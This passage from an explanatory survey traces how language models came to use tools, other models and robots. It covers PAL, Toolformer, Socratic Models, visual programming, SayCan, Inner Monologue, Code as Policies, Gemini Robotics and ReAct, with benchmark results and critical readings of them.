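Exact arithmetic mattered most in their tests on financial reports. On FinQA, whose questions often involve numbers in the millions, the method raised Codex's score from 40.4% to 64.5%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers accepted chain-of-thought answers off by up to a tenth of a percent. In a later test with GPT-4, the gain was only 5 points on GSM8K, where chain-of-thought already reached 92.0%, but 16 points on FinQA.

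Some problems required another call to the model after the calculation. In one, a program calculated that two trains would meet after 2.05 hours, but the question asked for a time of day. The scaffold sent the number and the question back to the model, which had to turn 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. into a clock time.

### Errors that an interpreter cannot catch

An interpreter does not correct a program that sets up a problem wrongly. The PAL paper has a problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 132 and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A chain-of-thought answer subtracted the 6 loaves instead of adding them and got 62 instead of 74. The arithmetic was correct, so Python would also return 62 for `200 - 132 - 6`.

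PAL still missed 28% of GSM8K problems. Nearly all of these failures must have been programs that misstated the problem or didn't run, because Python does not make mistakes with numbers of this size, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems are faulty.

Majority voting is a limited remedy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples reduce random variation but may not correct a systematic error the samples share. If most of 40 programs are based on the same misreading of the question, majority voting selects their wrong answer.

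The difficulty persists with much newer models and stricter checkers. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems with answers computed by a solver, warns that a solver can run correctly and still not answer the original question. Two models translated each problem independently, with human review as a further check, but this could not rule out shared misreadings. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Human auditors reviewed 67 translations by one agent that the paper's judges had rejected, and confirmed translation errors in 54 of them.

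### Training a model to make the call

PAL's user has to know in advance that a problem calls for Python and supply examples of its use. The alternative is to train the model to call tools without such examples. *TALM* (Parisi, 2022) started from a small number of demonstrations and added to them through "self-play". The model attempted more tasks with its tools, successful attempts were added to the training data, and the process repeated. The model learned to use a calculator and a search engine for particular tasks.

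In *Toolformer* (Meta, February 2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues aimed at general use. They started with ordinary web text and GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a few examples, which GPT-J used to insert possible calls into the text. A program ran every call and discarded those that didn't help. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls included, such as `400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed the test`.

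The filter between those steps needs no human judgement. It measures how hard the following words are to predict, using the model's own probabilities:

*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ⱼ · log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁).

Here *z* is extra text placed in front of the passage, and the sum runs over the tokens *x*ⱼ that follow the position of the call. The weights *w*ⱼ shrink steadily and reach zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right next to it. *L*⁺ is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the loss with no call or with a call whose result is missing, whichever is lower. The program keeps a call only if

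*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold set for each tool. Including the call without its result matters because the wording of a question can itself hint at the next words.

In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a call to a question-answering tool scored 2.08 because the answer made "6,853 kilometers" much easier to predict. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", the model generated a calculator call to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was useless, and the call scored −0.02. The filter was imperfect, because an irrelevant search about a "fast train" scored 0.92, higher than a correct translation of a Portuguese heading. The filter was also inefficient for arithmetic, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

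Schick and colleagues could test the tools' effect by disabling tool calls in the finished model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Toolformer, calls off | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer, calls on | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

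Training on calculator calls helped a little even with the calculator turned off, but most of the gain came from using it. PAL scored far higher on SVAMP, at 79.4%, but it used Codex, a much larger model, and had worked examples in its input.

Lookups gave mixed results. Toolformer could query a question-answering system that was itself a language model with a retriever. On T-REx, a test that asks for a missing fact, this raised accuracy from 34.9% to 53.5%, well above GPT-3's 39.8%. On TriviaQA, where Toolformer had only a simple Wikipedia search, accuracy rose by only about two points, and GPT-3 still scored much higher. Unlike WebGPT, Toolformer could not rephrase a query that returned nothing useful.

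Schick and colleagues describe Toolformer as deciding for itself when to use a tool, but their program made calls much more likely by starting one whenever the marker that opens a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. On one set of questions, requiring the marker to be the most likely token cut the share of questions with a call from 100% to 8.5% and accuracy from 26.3% to 19.3%. The program also allowed only one call per input. The training data had no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input, so the model couldn't have learned to chain tools.

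Later models make many tool calls in one answer. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could write and run Python while reasoning and continue from the result. Researchers now call this tool-integrated reasoning, and much of their work is on training models to do it with less human data. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses none of the few demonstrations that TALM and Toolformer needed. One agent invents tasks, another tries to solve them with tools, and both improve through reinforcement learning.

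## How can models trained on different kinds of data work together through text?

A tool can also be another neural network. In early 2022, GPT-3 could write a caption but could not take an image as input. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on captioned images, could score how well a caption fitted an image but could not write one. In April 2022, Zeng and colleagues at Google connected models like these with a short program and no further training. The program turned CLIP's output into words and added them to GPT-3's input. The combination beat earlier captioning systems that had no training for the task, but GPT-3 received only the details that the program had put into words. In one test, GPT-3 did about as well without any information from the image.

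### A graph of models

Zeng and colleagues define a Socratic Model as a graph whose nodes are frozen models or outside services such as web search, and whose links carry text between them. The same model can appear at more than one node. The name refers to the Socratic method of reasoning through dialogue.

In image captioning, two models take turns:

1. CLIP compares the image with lists of names. The lists cover 365 kinds of place, a large set of objects, four types of image (photo, cartoon, sketch and painting) and six phrases for the number of people.
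2. The program puts the best matches into a template. For a market scene, the prompt might include `There are many people. I think there might be a banana, a stall, a basket in this photo.`
3. GPT-3 completes the prompt 20 times, with enough randomness that the captions differ.
4. CLIP scores each caption against the image, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Zeng and colleagues write this as

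caption = *f*³(*f*²(*f*¹(image))),

where the superscripts number the steps, *f*¹ and *f*³ use CLIP, and *f*² uses GPT-3. The last step is best-of-*n* sampling, with CLIP in place of WebGPT's reward model.

An outside service can join the graph in the same way. In a cooking demonstration, the prompt included an instruction to start the reply with "(image)" when something was better shown than described. When the user asked to see what stiff peaks of egg white looked like, GPT-3 produced that marker, and CLIP searched a video of the recipe for a matching frame.

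The captioning test used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The score, CIDEr, can exceed 100. It measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with the human ones, giving rarer phrases more weight.

| System | Training on COCO | CIDEr, 100 images | CIDEr, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | None | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Socratic Models, no examples | None | 44.5 | not reported |
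| MAGIC | Captions without their images | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| Socratic Models, three examples | None | 76.3 | not reported |
| ClipCap | Images with their captions | 152.4 | 113.1 |

Zeng and colleagues used only 100 images because a run cost about $150 in GPT-3 calls. Results from a sample this small are noisy, as ClipCap's two scores show, but the differences between the systems are large.

The three examples were captions from the COCO training set, so they contained no information about the test images. They still raised the score by almost 32 points, presumably because they showed GPT-3 the plain style of COCO captions. In one published comparison, ClipCap described a wooden table in front of a window, while GPT-3 described an inviting dining space with plenty of natural light. Much of the original gap to the fine-tuned system therefore came from wording rather than from what CLIP had recognized.

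### A video as a written log

Zeng and colleagues also used this method to answer questions about first-person video. For each selected frame, CLIP ranks places and objects, GPT-3 suggests activities that fit them, CLIP picks the most likely activity, and GPT-3 writes a one-sentence summary. The program joins the summaries into a timestamped log. GPT-3 then answers questions about the video from this log, so the task becomes reading comprehension.

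The language model adds knowledge about ordinary life. Given a front porch, a package and a door, it can suggest "receiving a package", an activity missing from most action-recognition datasets. When asked why the wearer had gone to the front porch, the system answered that it was to receive a package.

A log of every frame would not fit in GPT-3's context, so the program has to select frames. It can sample them at regular intervals, but this may miss a brief event such as adding salt to a pot. It can also use CLIP to search for frames related to the question, but these may not contain the answer. For example, a search for "why was I chopping wood today?" finds the chopping but not the later campfire that explains it.

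An early mistake can also pass through the whole chain. CLIP wrongly detected a hamster in one frame of a staircase, and the log then recorded a hamster on the stairs. GPT-3 could not check this because it received only text. Adding sound helped in this case. GPT-3 proposed five sounds that might occur there, an audio model ranked footsteps highest, and the new summary included footsteps but no hamster. However, the audio model was less reliable than CLIP, and Zeng and colleagues left it out of most of their demonstrations.

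GPT-3 sometimes corrected CLIP's mistakes by writing the most plausible story. Given "nursing home, landfill, living room" as possible places, along with wine, a wine glass and a woman, it wrote about enjoying wine with a friend or loved one. This tendency can also remove unusual things that really happened. Zeng and colleagues' example is a purple unicorn, which might be someone in a Halloween costume. They presented these video answers as demonstrations and did not measure how often they were right.

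### How much came from the image?

Concadia is a dataset that pairs images from Wikipedia with text from their articles. A system has to write either a caption that links the image to the article, such as "a photo of Abraham Lincoln", or a description of what the image shows, such as a bearded man in a suit. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-3 the article text and CLIP's labels for the image, and reported large gains over a system fine-tuned on 77,534 images. In an appendix, they repeated the test without CLIP's labels.

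| What the system used | Captions (CIDEr) | Descriptions (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fine-tuned system | 11.3 | 17.4 |
| GPT-3 with the article and CLIP's labels | 38.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-3 with the article only | 40.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3 with the article, the image and a human description | 93.8 | not applicable |

GPT-3 did slightly better without the image, so the rise from 11.3 to 38.9 is not evidence that combining vision with language improved the captions. An article about Lincoln supplies the name that the caption needs, while a label such as "suit" does not. Zeng and colleagues also warned that GPT-3's training data may have included some of the same Wikipedia text. The image did help with descriptions, contributing 2.0 of the 5.2 points gained over the earlier system.

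The score of 93.8 suggests that better descriptions of the image could improve captions a great deal. It probably overstates the improvement, since a human description may share phrases with the human caption.

A test on MSR-VTT, a collection of short web videos, gives better evidence for combining models. The task is to find the right caption for a video. The baseline ranked captions by how closely they matched the frames according to CLIP. Zeng and colleagues kept the same CLIP data and added the soundtrack. A speech-recognition service transcribed it, GPT-3 summarized the transcript, and RoBERTa, a smaller language model, compared the summary with each caption. The program multiplied the two similarities:

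score = CLIP similarity(caption, video) × RoBERTa similarity(caption, summary).

The top-ranked caption was correct for 44.7% of the videos, up from 40.3%. (The paper's introduction gives the baseline as 40.7%.) The program used the new score only for the 1,007 of 2,990 videos with at least 100 characters of transcript. Accuracy on those videos rose from 41.5% to 54.9%. Speech evidently supplied information that the frames lacked. The comparison does not show whether GPT-3's summary worked better than the raw transcript would have.

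### What the words leave out

The COCO captions often lacked details such as the color of a shirt, a facial expression or the position of one object relative to another. CLIP's lists of categories did not cover these details, so GPT-3 never received them. Zeng and colleagues suggested using more capable vision models to fix this.

Vision models have improved greatly since then, but converting images to text still loses information. *CaptionQA* (2025) tested how well questions can be answered from captions instead of images. GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, differed by only about 9 points when answering directly from the images, but by 32.3 points when the answers came from the captions they wrote. Models that are similarly good at answering questions about an image can therefore differ widely in how well they write down what someone else would need to know about it. A captioning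 model also has to choose what to include before it knows the question.

*SMMBench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, found a smaller loss when captions replaced images and other non-text evidence. The captions preserved much of the relevant information, though scores stayed below those with the original evidence. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) cites a 2023 test on Brazil's national high school exam in which GPT-4 often did better with written transcriptions of the visual material than with the images themselves. An exam diagram may consist largely of labels and numbers, which are easier to put into text than a facial expression.

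### Programs that pass images along

In Socratic Models, people fixed the order of the calls for each task. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) had GPT-3 write a new program for every question. Like PAL, which also came out in November 2022, their system, VisProg, prompted the model with example programs. GPT-3 writes each program without any information about the image. Each line calls one of 20 modules, such as an object detector, a cropping function or a model that answers simple questions about a picture.

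One example question is whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets. The program finds those people, crops the area on one side of them and checks the crop for a small truck. The crop stays an image. GPT-3's text specifies what to do with the image and does not have to describe it, so less visual information is lost than when a caption is the only link between the models.

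On a sample from GQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, VisProg scored 50.5% by majority vote over five runs with different examples. Its question-answering module alone scored 47.8%. A single VisProg run scored 48.2% with randomly chosen examples and 50.0% with a hand-picked set. Most of the gain therefore depended on the choice of examples or on repeated runs rather than on the program structure by itself.

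The visible steps helped people find errors. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected GQA answers and found that incorrect programs caused errors in 16% of them. On image-editing tasks, users could see what had gone wrong in the intermediate results and reword their instructions, which raised the success rate from 59.8% to 66.4%.

In March 2023, *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gave Codex a description of the available vision functions and had it write ordinary Python, including loops and conditions. When asked how many muffins each child in a picture could have for it to be fair, Codex wrote a program to find the muffins and the children, then divide the first count by the second. The detector found eight muffins and two children, so the program returned four.

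On GQA, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, while BLIP-2, the model it used to answer simple questions, scored 44.7% alone. The gain was larger on RefCOCO, where a system has to locate the object a phrase refers to. ViperGPT scored 72.0%, compared with 55.0% for its object detector alone. Phrases in RefCOCO often describe where something is, and a program can compare positions exactly. Models trained for the task scored much higher, up to 94.0%.

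### Chat models that direct other models

Microsoft researchers built two systems in March 2023 that worked through conversation. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin et al., 2023) connected an OpenAI language model to 22 vision models that could describe, generate or edit images. The program saved each image as a file and gave the language model the filename instead of the image. A user could upload a picture of a yellow flower and ask for a red flower based on the picture's depth, in the style of a cartoon. The language model then called a depth estimator, an image generator and a style-changing model in turn, giving each the filename from the previous step.

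Each filename also recorded the image's history, including the operation that produced it and the file it came from. The program added a reminder to every user message that the model must use tools to observe images rather than imagine them. Wu and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and showed what went wrong in individual conversations, but they did not report a benchmark score. For example, when a tool had no clear name, the model guessed at names until it found one that existed or ran into an error.

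*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) draws on a much larger supply of models. It uses ChatGPT to direct models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. ChatGPT first turns a request into a list of tasks and notes which ones need another task's output. For each task, the program finds models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into ChatGPT's context. ChatGPT picks one, the program runs it, and ChatGPT writes a reply from the results. Unlike MRKL's router, ChatGPT chooses from written descriptions, so it needs no retraining when someone adds a model.

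Human judges found that HuggingGPT fulfilled 63.1% of 130 requests with GPT-3.5 as the controller, but only 15.6% with Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. The specialist models were of little use without a language model that could plan the work. Even GPT-3.5 produced a reasonable plan for only 78.5% of the requests, and more requests failed after planning.

### Training on images and text together

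Models can also be linked by a trained connection instead of text. *Flamingo* (2022), published in the same month as Socratic Models, introduced DeepMind's Flamingo model. It also started from a frozen vision model and a frozen language model, but DeepMind trained new layers between them. These layers pass visual information to the language model as lists of numbers, so nobody has to decide in advance which words describe the image.

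For a while, the two approaches had similar scores on some tasks. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9% and Flamingo 50.6%, with neither trained on the dataset. In one example, a photo shows a toy bear, and the question is what the real animal does in winter. ViperGPT identified the bear and then queried GPT-3 about bears. PromptCap, which also linked its models through text, had the highest score that Surís and colleagues listed, 58.8%. Its captioning model was trained to write captions that fit the question, which reduces the problem of choosing details without knowing the question.

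Zeng and colleagues expected joint training to remain the better choice where data were plentiful and offered their method for cases where data were scarce or expensive. Developers had plenty of data for general image understanding. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could take images as input, in the same month that Visual ChatGPT appeared, and users could upload pictures to ChatGPT starting that autumn. By 2025, leading general models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions directly from images.

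Zeng and colleagues had also worried that further training could make a model less general. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found little loss of text ability when models learned from images and text together. Compared with text-only models trained on the same amount of text, models with 1.7 billion parameters scored on average 0.1 points lower on text tasks, and models with 4 billion parameters scored 0.6 points lower. With equal computation, the text-only models led by 0.5 to 3.9 points, because 30% of the multimodal models' training sequences were image–text data. The result may not hold for commercial models, which are larger.

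### Where text still links models

Text is still a natural way to represent long videos, since a few sentences take up much less context than thousands of frames. *QCaption* (2026) describes a system much like the written log of 2022. One model picks out key frames, a second describes them, and a language model combines the descriptions and answers questions. The result still depends heavily on the prompt used to combine the descriptions, which determines what the language model keeps.

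Text also lets people inspect and search what passes between models. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a model write several captions for each image and classifies the image from the captions alone, so a person can read everything the classifier used. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) searches for images through written descriptions, and its developers claim advantages for privacy and long search texts. *BLUEX Revisited* instead uses captions to test text-only models on exam questions that contain images.

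Researchers are still developing visual programming too, though they no longer always keep the component models frozen. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) builds on VisProg, uses the newer DeepSeek-V3 to write the programs, and adds a training stage based on the programs that ran successfully. Commercial models now use part of the idea. OpenAI's o3 can crop, enlarge or rotate a picture with tools while it reasons, and it receives the result as an image.

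## How did a language model come to plan a robot's actions?

In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to plan a robot's actions by limiting the model to the robot's existing skills and estimating whether each one would work at that moment. The robot carried out everyday requests in a real kitchen. Better language models improved the plans, but a good plan still failed when the robot's arm could not complete an action.

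### Sensible plans that a simulator could not run

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, January 2022) tested whether GPT-3 could plan household tasks without being trained to do so. The tests used VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character follows commands built from 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open". GPT-3's input contained one example task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task, but no information about the room.

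Ten people judged whether the plans for 88 tasks would work. On average they accepted 77.9% of GPT-3's plans and 70.1% of plans that people had written for the same tasks. The difference is small compared with the variation between judges, and the human writers, unlike GPT-3, could use only the simulator's commands. But the simulator could run just 7.8% of GPT-3's plans. A plan can fail because the simulator has no command for a phrase like "microwave the chocolate milk", or because the plan leaves out an obvious step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

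Huang and colleagues therefore had a program translate each step into one of the 47,522 steps that the simulator allowed. GPT-3 wrote several candidate phrases *â* for the next step, and a smaller language model measured how close each was in meaning to every allowed action *a*. The program chose the action with the highest value of

similarity(*â*, *a*) + *β* · *P*(*â*),

where *P* is GPT-3's average log-probability for the words of the phrase and *β* sets how much that counts. The program then added the allowed action to the input in place of GPT-3's own phrase, so GPT-3 planned the next step from something the character could do. It also chose an example similar to the new task, such as shaving for applying lotion.

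With these changes, the simulator could run 73.1% of the plans. It could run only 40.1% when the program waited until GPT-3 had finished a plan before translating it. But the translated plans were somewhat less sensible, and the judges accepted 66.1% of them. A combined step such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" has no single equivalent among the allowed actions, so the translation could lose part of it.

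The method also couldn't adapt a plan to the situation. GPT-3 would produce the same kind of plan whether the milk was in the fridge or already in the character's hand.

### How SayCan chose an action

SayCan, which Google presented in April 2022, added information about the robot's situation. The robot had wheels, one arm, a camera and a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". Ahn and colleagues describe 551 of these skills, which include moving objects, opening drawers and driving to a location. In their tests, they used the skills that were most reliable and easiest to combine.

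SayCan presented the task to its language model as a dialogue in which a person makes a request and the robot answers "I would: 1." The model then calculated how probable each skill's description was as the next piece of text. Because the model scored these descriptions instead of writing a plan freely, every step was within the robot's abilities, and no separate step was needed to translate the plan into skills.

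A second number, the affordance, estimates the probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's current position. It comes from a value function, a neural network that takes the camera image and the skill's description as input. Ahn and colleagues trained it through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Because the reward is always 1 or 0, the expected reward equals the probability of success.

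The program multiplies the two numbers:

score = *p*(ℓ | *i*) × *p*(*c* | *s*, ℓ).

Here ℓ is the skill's description, *i* is the instruction plus the steps chosen so far, *s* is the current state, and *c* means that the robot completes the skill. The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with probability *p*(ℓ | *i*). This is an approximation, because the language model estimates only how likely the description's words are to come next.

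Suppose someone says to the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The robot is standing in front of an apple, with no sponge in view. The scores below are invented.

| Skill | Language model's score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

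Picking up the sponge gets the highest score from the language model, but the robot can't reach it yet. The apple is easy to pick up, so that action has the highest affordance score, though it wouldn't help with a spill. When the two scores are multiplied, finding a sponge ranks first.

The robot then carries out that skill, and the program adds "find a sponge" to the model's input. With the sponge now in view, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. If the language model gives that step 0.80, the product is 0.68, and the robot picks up the sponge. The process repeats until "done" has the highest score. In the real system, the full plan for a similar request was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and stop, leaving the person to wipe up the spill.

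### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using a frozen PaLM as the language model. Some instructions named a single action, while others required many steps or left the system to infer the object, such as a request for a drink and a snack after a workout. Three people judged each plan and three judged each execution. A plan or execution counted as successful if at least two of its three judges agreed that it was.

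| Setting | Correct plans | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot's skills were trained | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |

In the real kitchen, planning was almost as good, but execution was clearly worse. About 19% of the instructions failed because the plan was wrong, and another 21% failed even though the plan was right.

The researchers measured the effect of affordances by removing them in two ways. When the program chose the skill with the highest language score, 67% of the plans were correct. When PaLM wrote its steps freely and the program matched each to the most similar skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done, 74% were correct.

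The versions without affordances scored 67% and 74% overall, and the version that used them to ground the language model scored 84%. These are gains of about a quarter and a seventh, so they don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that grounding "nearly doubles" performance. The comparison also covers only plans, because the paper reports no executions for the versions without affordances.

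The claim better fits one group of 11 instructions, which tested whether the system took account of the current situation. For example, an instruction might ask for a coke to be put on the counter when the robot had already done part of the task. SayCan planned seven of the 11 correctly, while the versions without affordances planned four and two. The claim may also predate these figures, since the paper's second version added the PaLM results.

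The language model made a much larger difference. When the researchers gave each instruction directly to the robot's controller, it completed none of the tasks. When a program matched the instruction to the most similar known command, the robot completed 9%, all of which required only a single action. The controller had learned only short commands, so it could not break a longer request into parts.

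### Better plans and better hands

SayCan kept the planner separate from the skills, so the researchers could replace one without changing the other. They compared PaLM with FLAN, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. With the same robot in the mock kitchen, PaLM raised the share of correct plans from 70% to 84% and the share of successful executions from 61% to 74%. On the longest tasks, correct plans rose from 47% to 73%.

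The better language model did not help on the 11 instructions about the current situation, where both models planned 64% of them correctly. Most failures in this group came from wrong affordances, which PaLM could not correct because it received no camera image.

To add drawer skills to SayCan, the researchers gave it the new skills' descriptions and value functions and added an example to the prompt. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer tasks correctly but completed only 33% of them. These tasks require a long chain of movements, and a failure at any point can ruin the whole task. To take a bag of chips out of a drawer, for example, the one-armed robot has to put the bag on the counter, close the drawer and pick the bag up again.

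Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors in their main test to the language model and 35% to the affordances. This split seems to cover only planning errors, since it has no category for a failed grasp, so it is compatible with their conclusion that the range and quality of the robot's skills were the main limit on the system.

PaLM often chose "done" too early on long tasks, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. The researchers found that chain-of-thought prompting could help. PaLM first wrote a short explanation of what the person wanted, and the program included that explanation in the input when scoring the skills. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the system chose a lime soda. The researchers showed several such successes but did not report a success rate.

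### Inner Monologue: telling the planner what happened

SayCan added each chosen skill to the language model's input whether or not the robot had succeeded. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the text still listed "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. The affordances could change with the new camera image, but the language model had no record of the failure.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, July 2022) added the missing observations as text. After each action, the program could insert a line stating whether the skill had succeeded and another listing the objects in view. The model could also ask a person a question and receive the answer in its input. This worked with a frozen language model and a few examples. *ReAct*, which came out that October, used a similar loop and included a comparison with a prompt in the style of *Inner Monologue*.

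The researchers ran 120 trials in SayCan's kitchen. In some of them, people deliberately disturbed the robot so that a skill failed.

| System | Success across all trials |
|---|---|
| SayCan | 30.8% |
| With reports of success or failure | 48.7% |
| With those reports and a list of objects | 60.4% |

SayCan's 30.8% success rate is not comparable with its earlier 74%, because the tasks were different and many trials included disturbances. In the disturbed trials, SayCan completed 12.5% of the simple manipulation tasks and none of the others, while the full Inner Monologue system completed between 33% and 75%, depending on the type of task. Inner Monologue also did better than SayCan in trials without disturbances, since the robot's skills sometimes fail on their own.

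A trained image classifier reported successes, but people supplied the lists of objects. The 60.4% therefore depends on very reliable information about the scene, and an automatic system might do worse. Feedback can also introduce errors, because the planner moves on too early if the classifier reports a success that did not happen. Sometimes the language model chose an object that was not there, despite the feedback.

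Text feedback also let the model change its approach instead of just trying again. In one demonstration, the robot had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl but failed to lift one that the researchers had made too heavy. After a person told the model that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task.

### Code as Policies: writing the plan as a program

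SayCan and Inner Monologue chose from existing skills. An instruction like "Move the coke can a bit to the right" is difficult for such a system unless someone has trained a skill for it. In September 2022, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead had Codex write a Python program for the robot. The method resembles PAL, which came out two months later, but the robot's program could call functions that locate objects and move the arm.

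For the coke can, a simple program might be:

```
x, y = get_position("coke can")
pick_up("coke can")
place("coke can", x + 0.1, y)
```

The vision system supplies the can's position, and the language model turns "a bit" into 0.1 metres. The same functions can handle many other distances and directions without new robot training.

A program can also contain loops. If the instruction is to move right until an apple comes into view, the code keeps the robot moving and repeatedly checks the object detector's output, so the robot can react to what the camera records without another call to the language model. In Inner Monologue, the program had to call the model again after every skill.

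Liang and colleagues tested Code as Policies in a simulation where a robot arm rearranged blocks and bowls. On multi-step tasks that were not among the prompt's examples, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a language model that planned in ordinary sentences. A system trained on 30,000 demonstrations failed all of these tasks. Code as Policies also completed 62% of unfamiliar tasks that required exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, which the sentence-based planner could not attempt. The researchers also demonstrated the method on real robots but did not measure its success rate there.

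Code as Policies gave the model more freedom than SayCan but assumed that every instruction was possible. SayCan's affordances had given some warning when an action was likely to fail. Before running a program, the Code as Policies scaffold rejected certain risky Python features, such as importing other software. This check protected the computer but could not detect unsafe movements, such as one that would knock over a glass.

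Later systems added more checks while the program runs. *Code-BT*, one of the examples in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), turns generated programs into behaviour trees, a common structure for robot control, and revises them using feedback during execution. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, connecting code to the physical world remains the central bottleneck because code consists of exact symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on contact, calibration and chance.

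### Planners and controllers in 2025 and 2026

Another approach is to train one model, called a vision-language-action model, to turn images and instructions directly into movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 was an influential example in 2023. Such a model doesn't need a fixed list of skills, so it might seem to make a separate planner unnecessary.

Google DeepMind's later robots still used a separate planner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) described a system with two models. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, receives images, divides the task into steps and decides when each step is finished. It calls the action model as a tool and instructs it in ordinary language. For example, if the planner is asked to pack a suitcase for London, it can look up the weather forecast and tell the action model to pack a rain jacket.

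The action model also does some planning. It can write short thoughts before the robot moves, such as "move the gripper to the left". In one demonstration, a water bottle slipped from a robot's right hand and landed near its left hand, and the model's next written thought was to pick it up with the left. Inner Monologue had needed a separate success detector to recover from such failures.

On eight long tasks, the action model alone scored up to 44% for progress, a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. With the planner, scores were often near 80%. The action model was smaller and mainly optimized for movement, so this difference doesn't show that planning and acting must stay separate.

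The team also replaced the planner while keeping the same action model, much as Ahn and colleagues had replaced FLAN with PaLM.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Failed movement | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a general model, while the other planner had extra training in physical and spatial reasoning. Most of the improvement came from better plans. With the stronger planner, failed movements were as common as planning errors.

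Google DeepMind kept this division in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a new planner that can also coordinate several robots. It can work out the next step during the current movement, which removes the pauses of earlier systems. The accompanying action model was still uneven. In company tests reported in *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, an article in the Italian trade publication Innovation Post, a humanoid robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of attempts at screwing one in.

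A newer action model followed in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described it as more dexterous and reliable. Robots using it sorted car parts in a Mercedes-Benz pilot project with a 96% success rate, according to *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a Belarusian news report from kv.by based on Google's announcement. That was one repetitive job, so the figure is weak evidence of how the robots would handle the varied requests in SayCan's kitchen.

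## What did ReAct gain by mixing reasoning with actions?

ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022, had a language model write out its reasoning between actions. In a simulated household, this worked much better than having the same model act without written reasoning, and it also helped in a simulated online shop. On questions that require several facts, ReAct scored slightly lower than a model that reasoned from memory alone. Other researchers later repeated the household test with newer models and found that written reasoning helped some and hurt others.

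### A thought is an action that changes only the context

Yao and colleagues defined ReAct as a change to the set of actions. An ordinary agent picks each action from a set *A*, such as the three Wikipedia commands. ReAct adds *L*, the set of all possible text:

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*.

When the model outputs free text instead of a command, the researchers call it a thought. The program runs no tool and returns no observation, and just adds the thought *â*ₜ to the context:

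*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ).

A thought can change what the model does next, because the model predicts its next action from a context that now includes the thought. The thought can't itself change a web page or move an object.

ReAct's `Search` command returned only the first five sentences of a page, or a list of similar titles if no page had the given name, and its `Lookup` command returned one matching sentence at a time. Better retrieval systems existed, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to find information through explicit reasoning.

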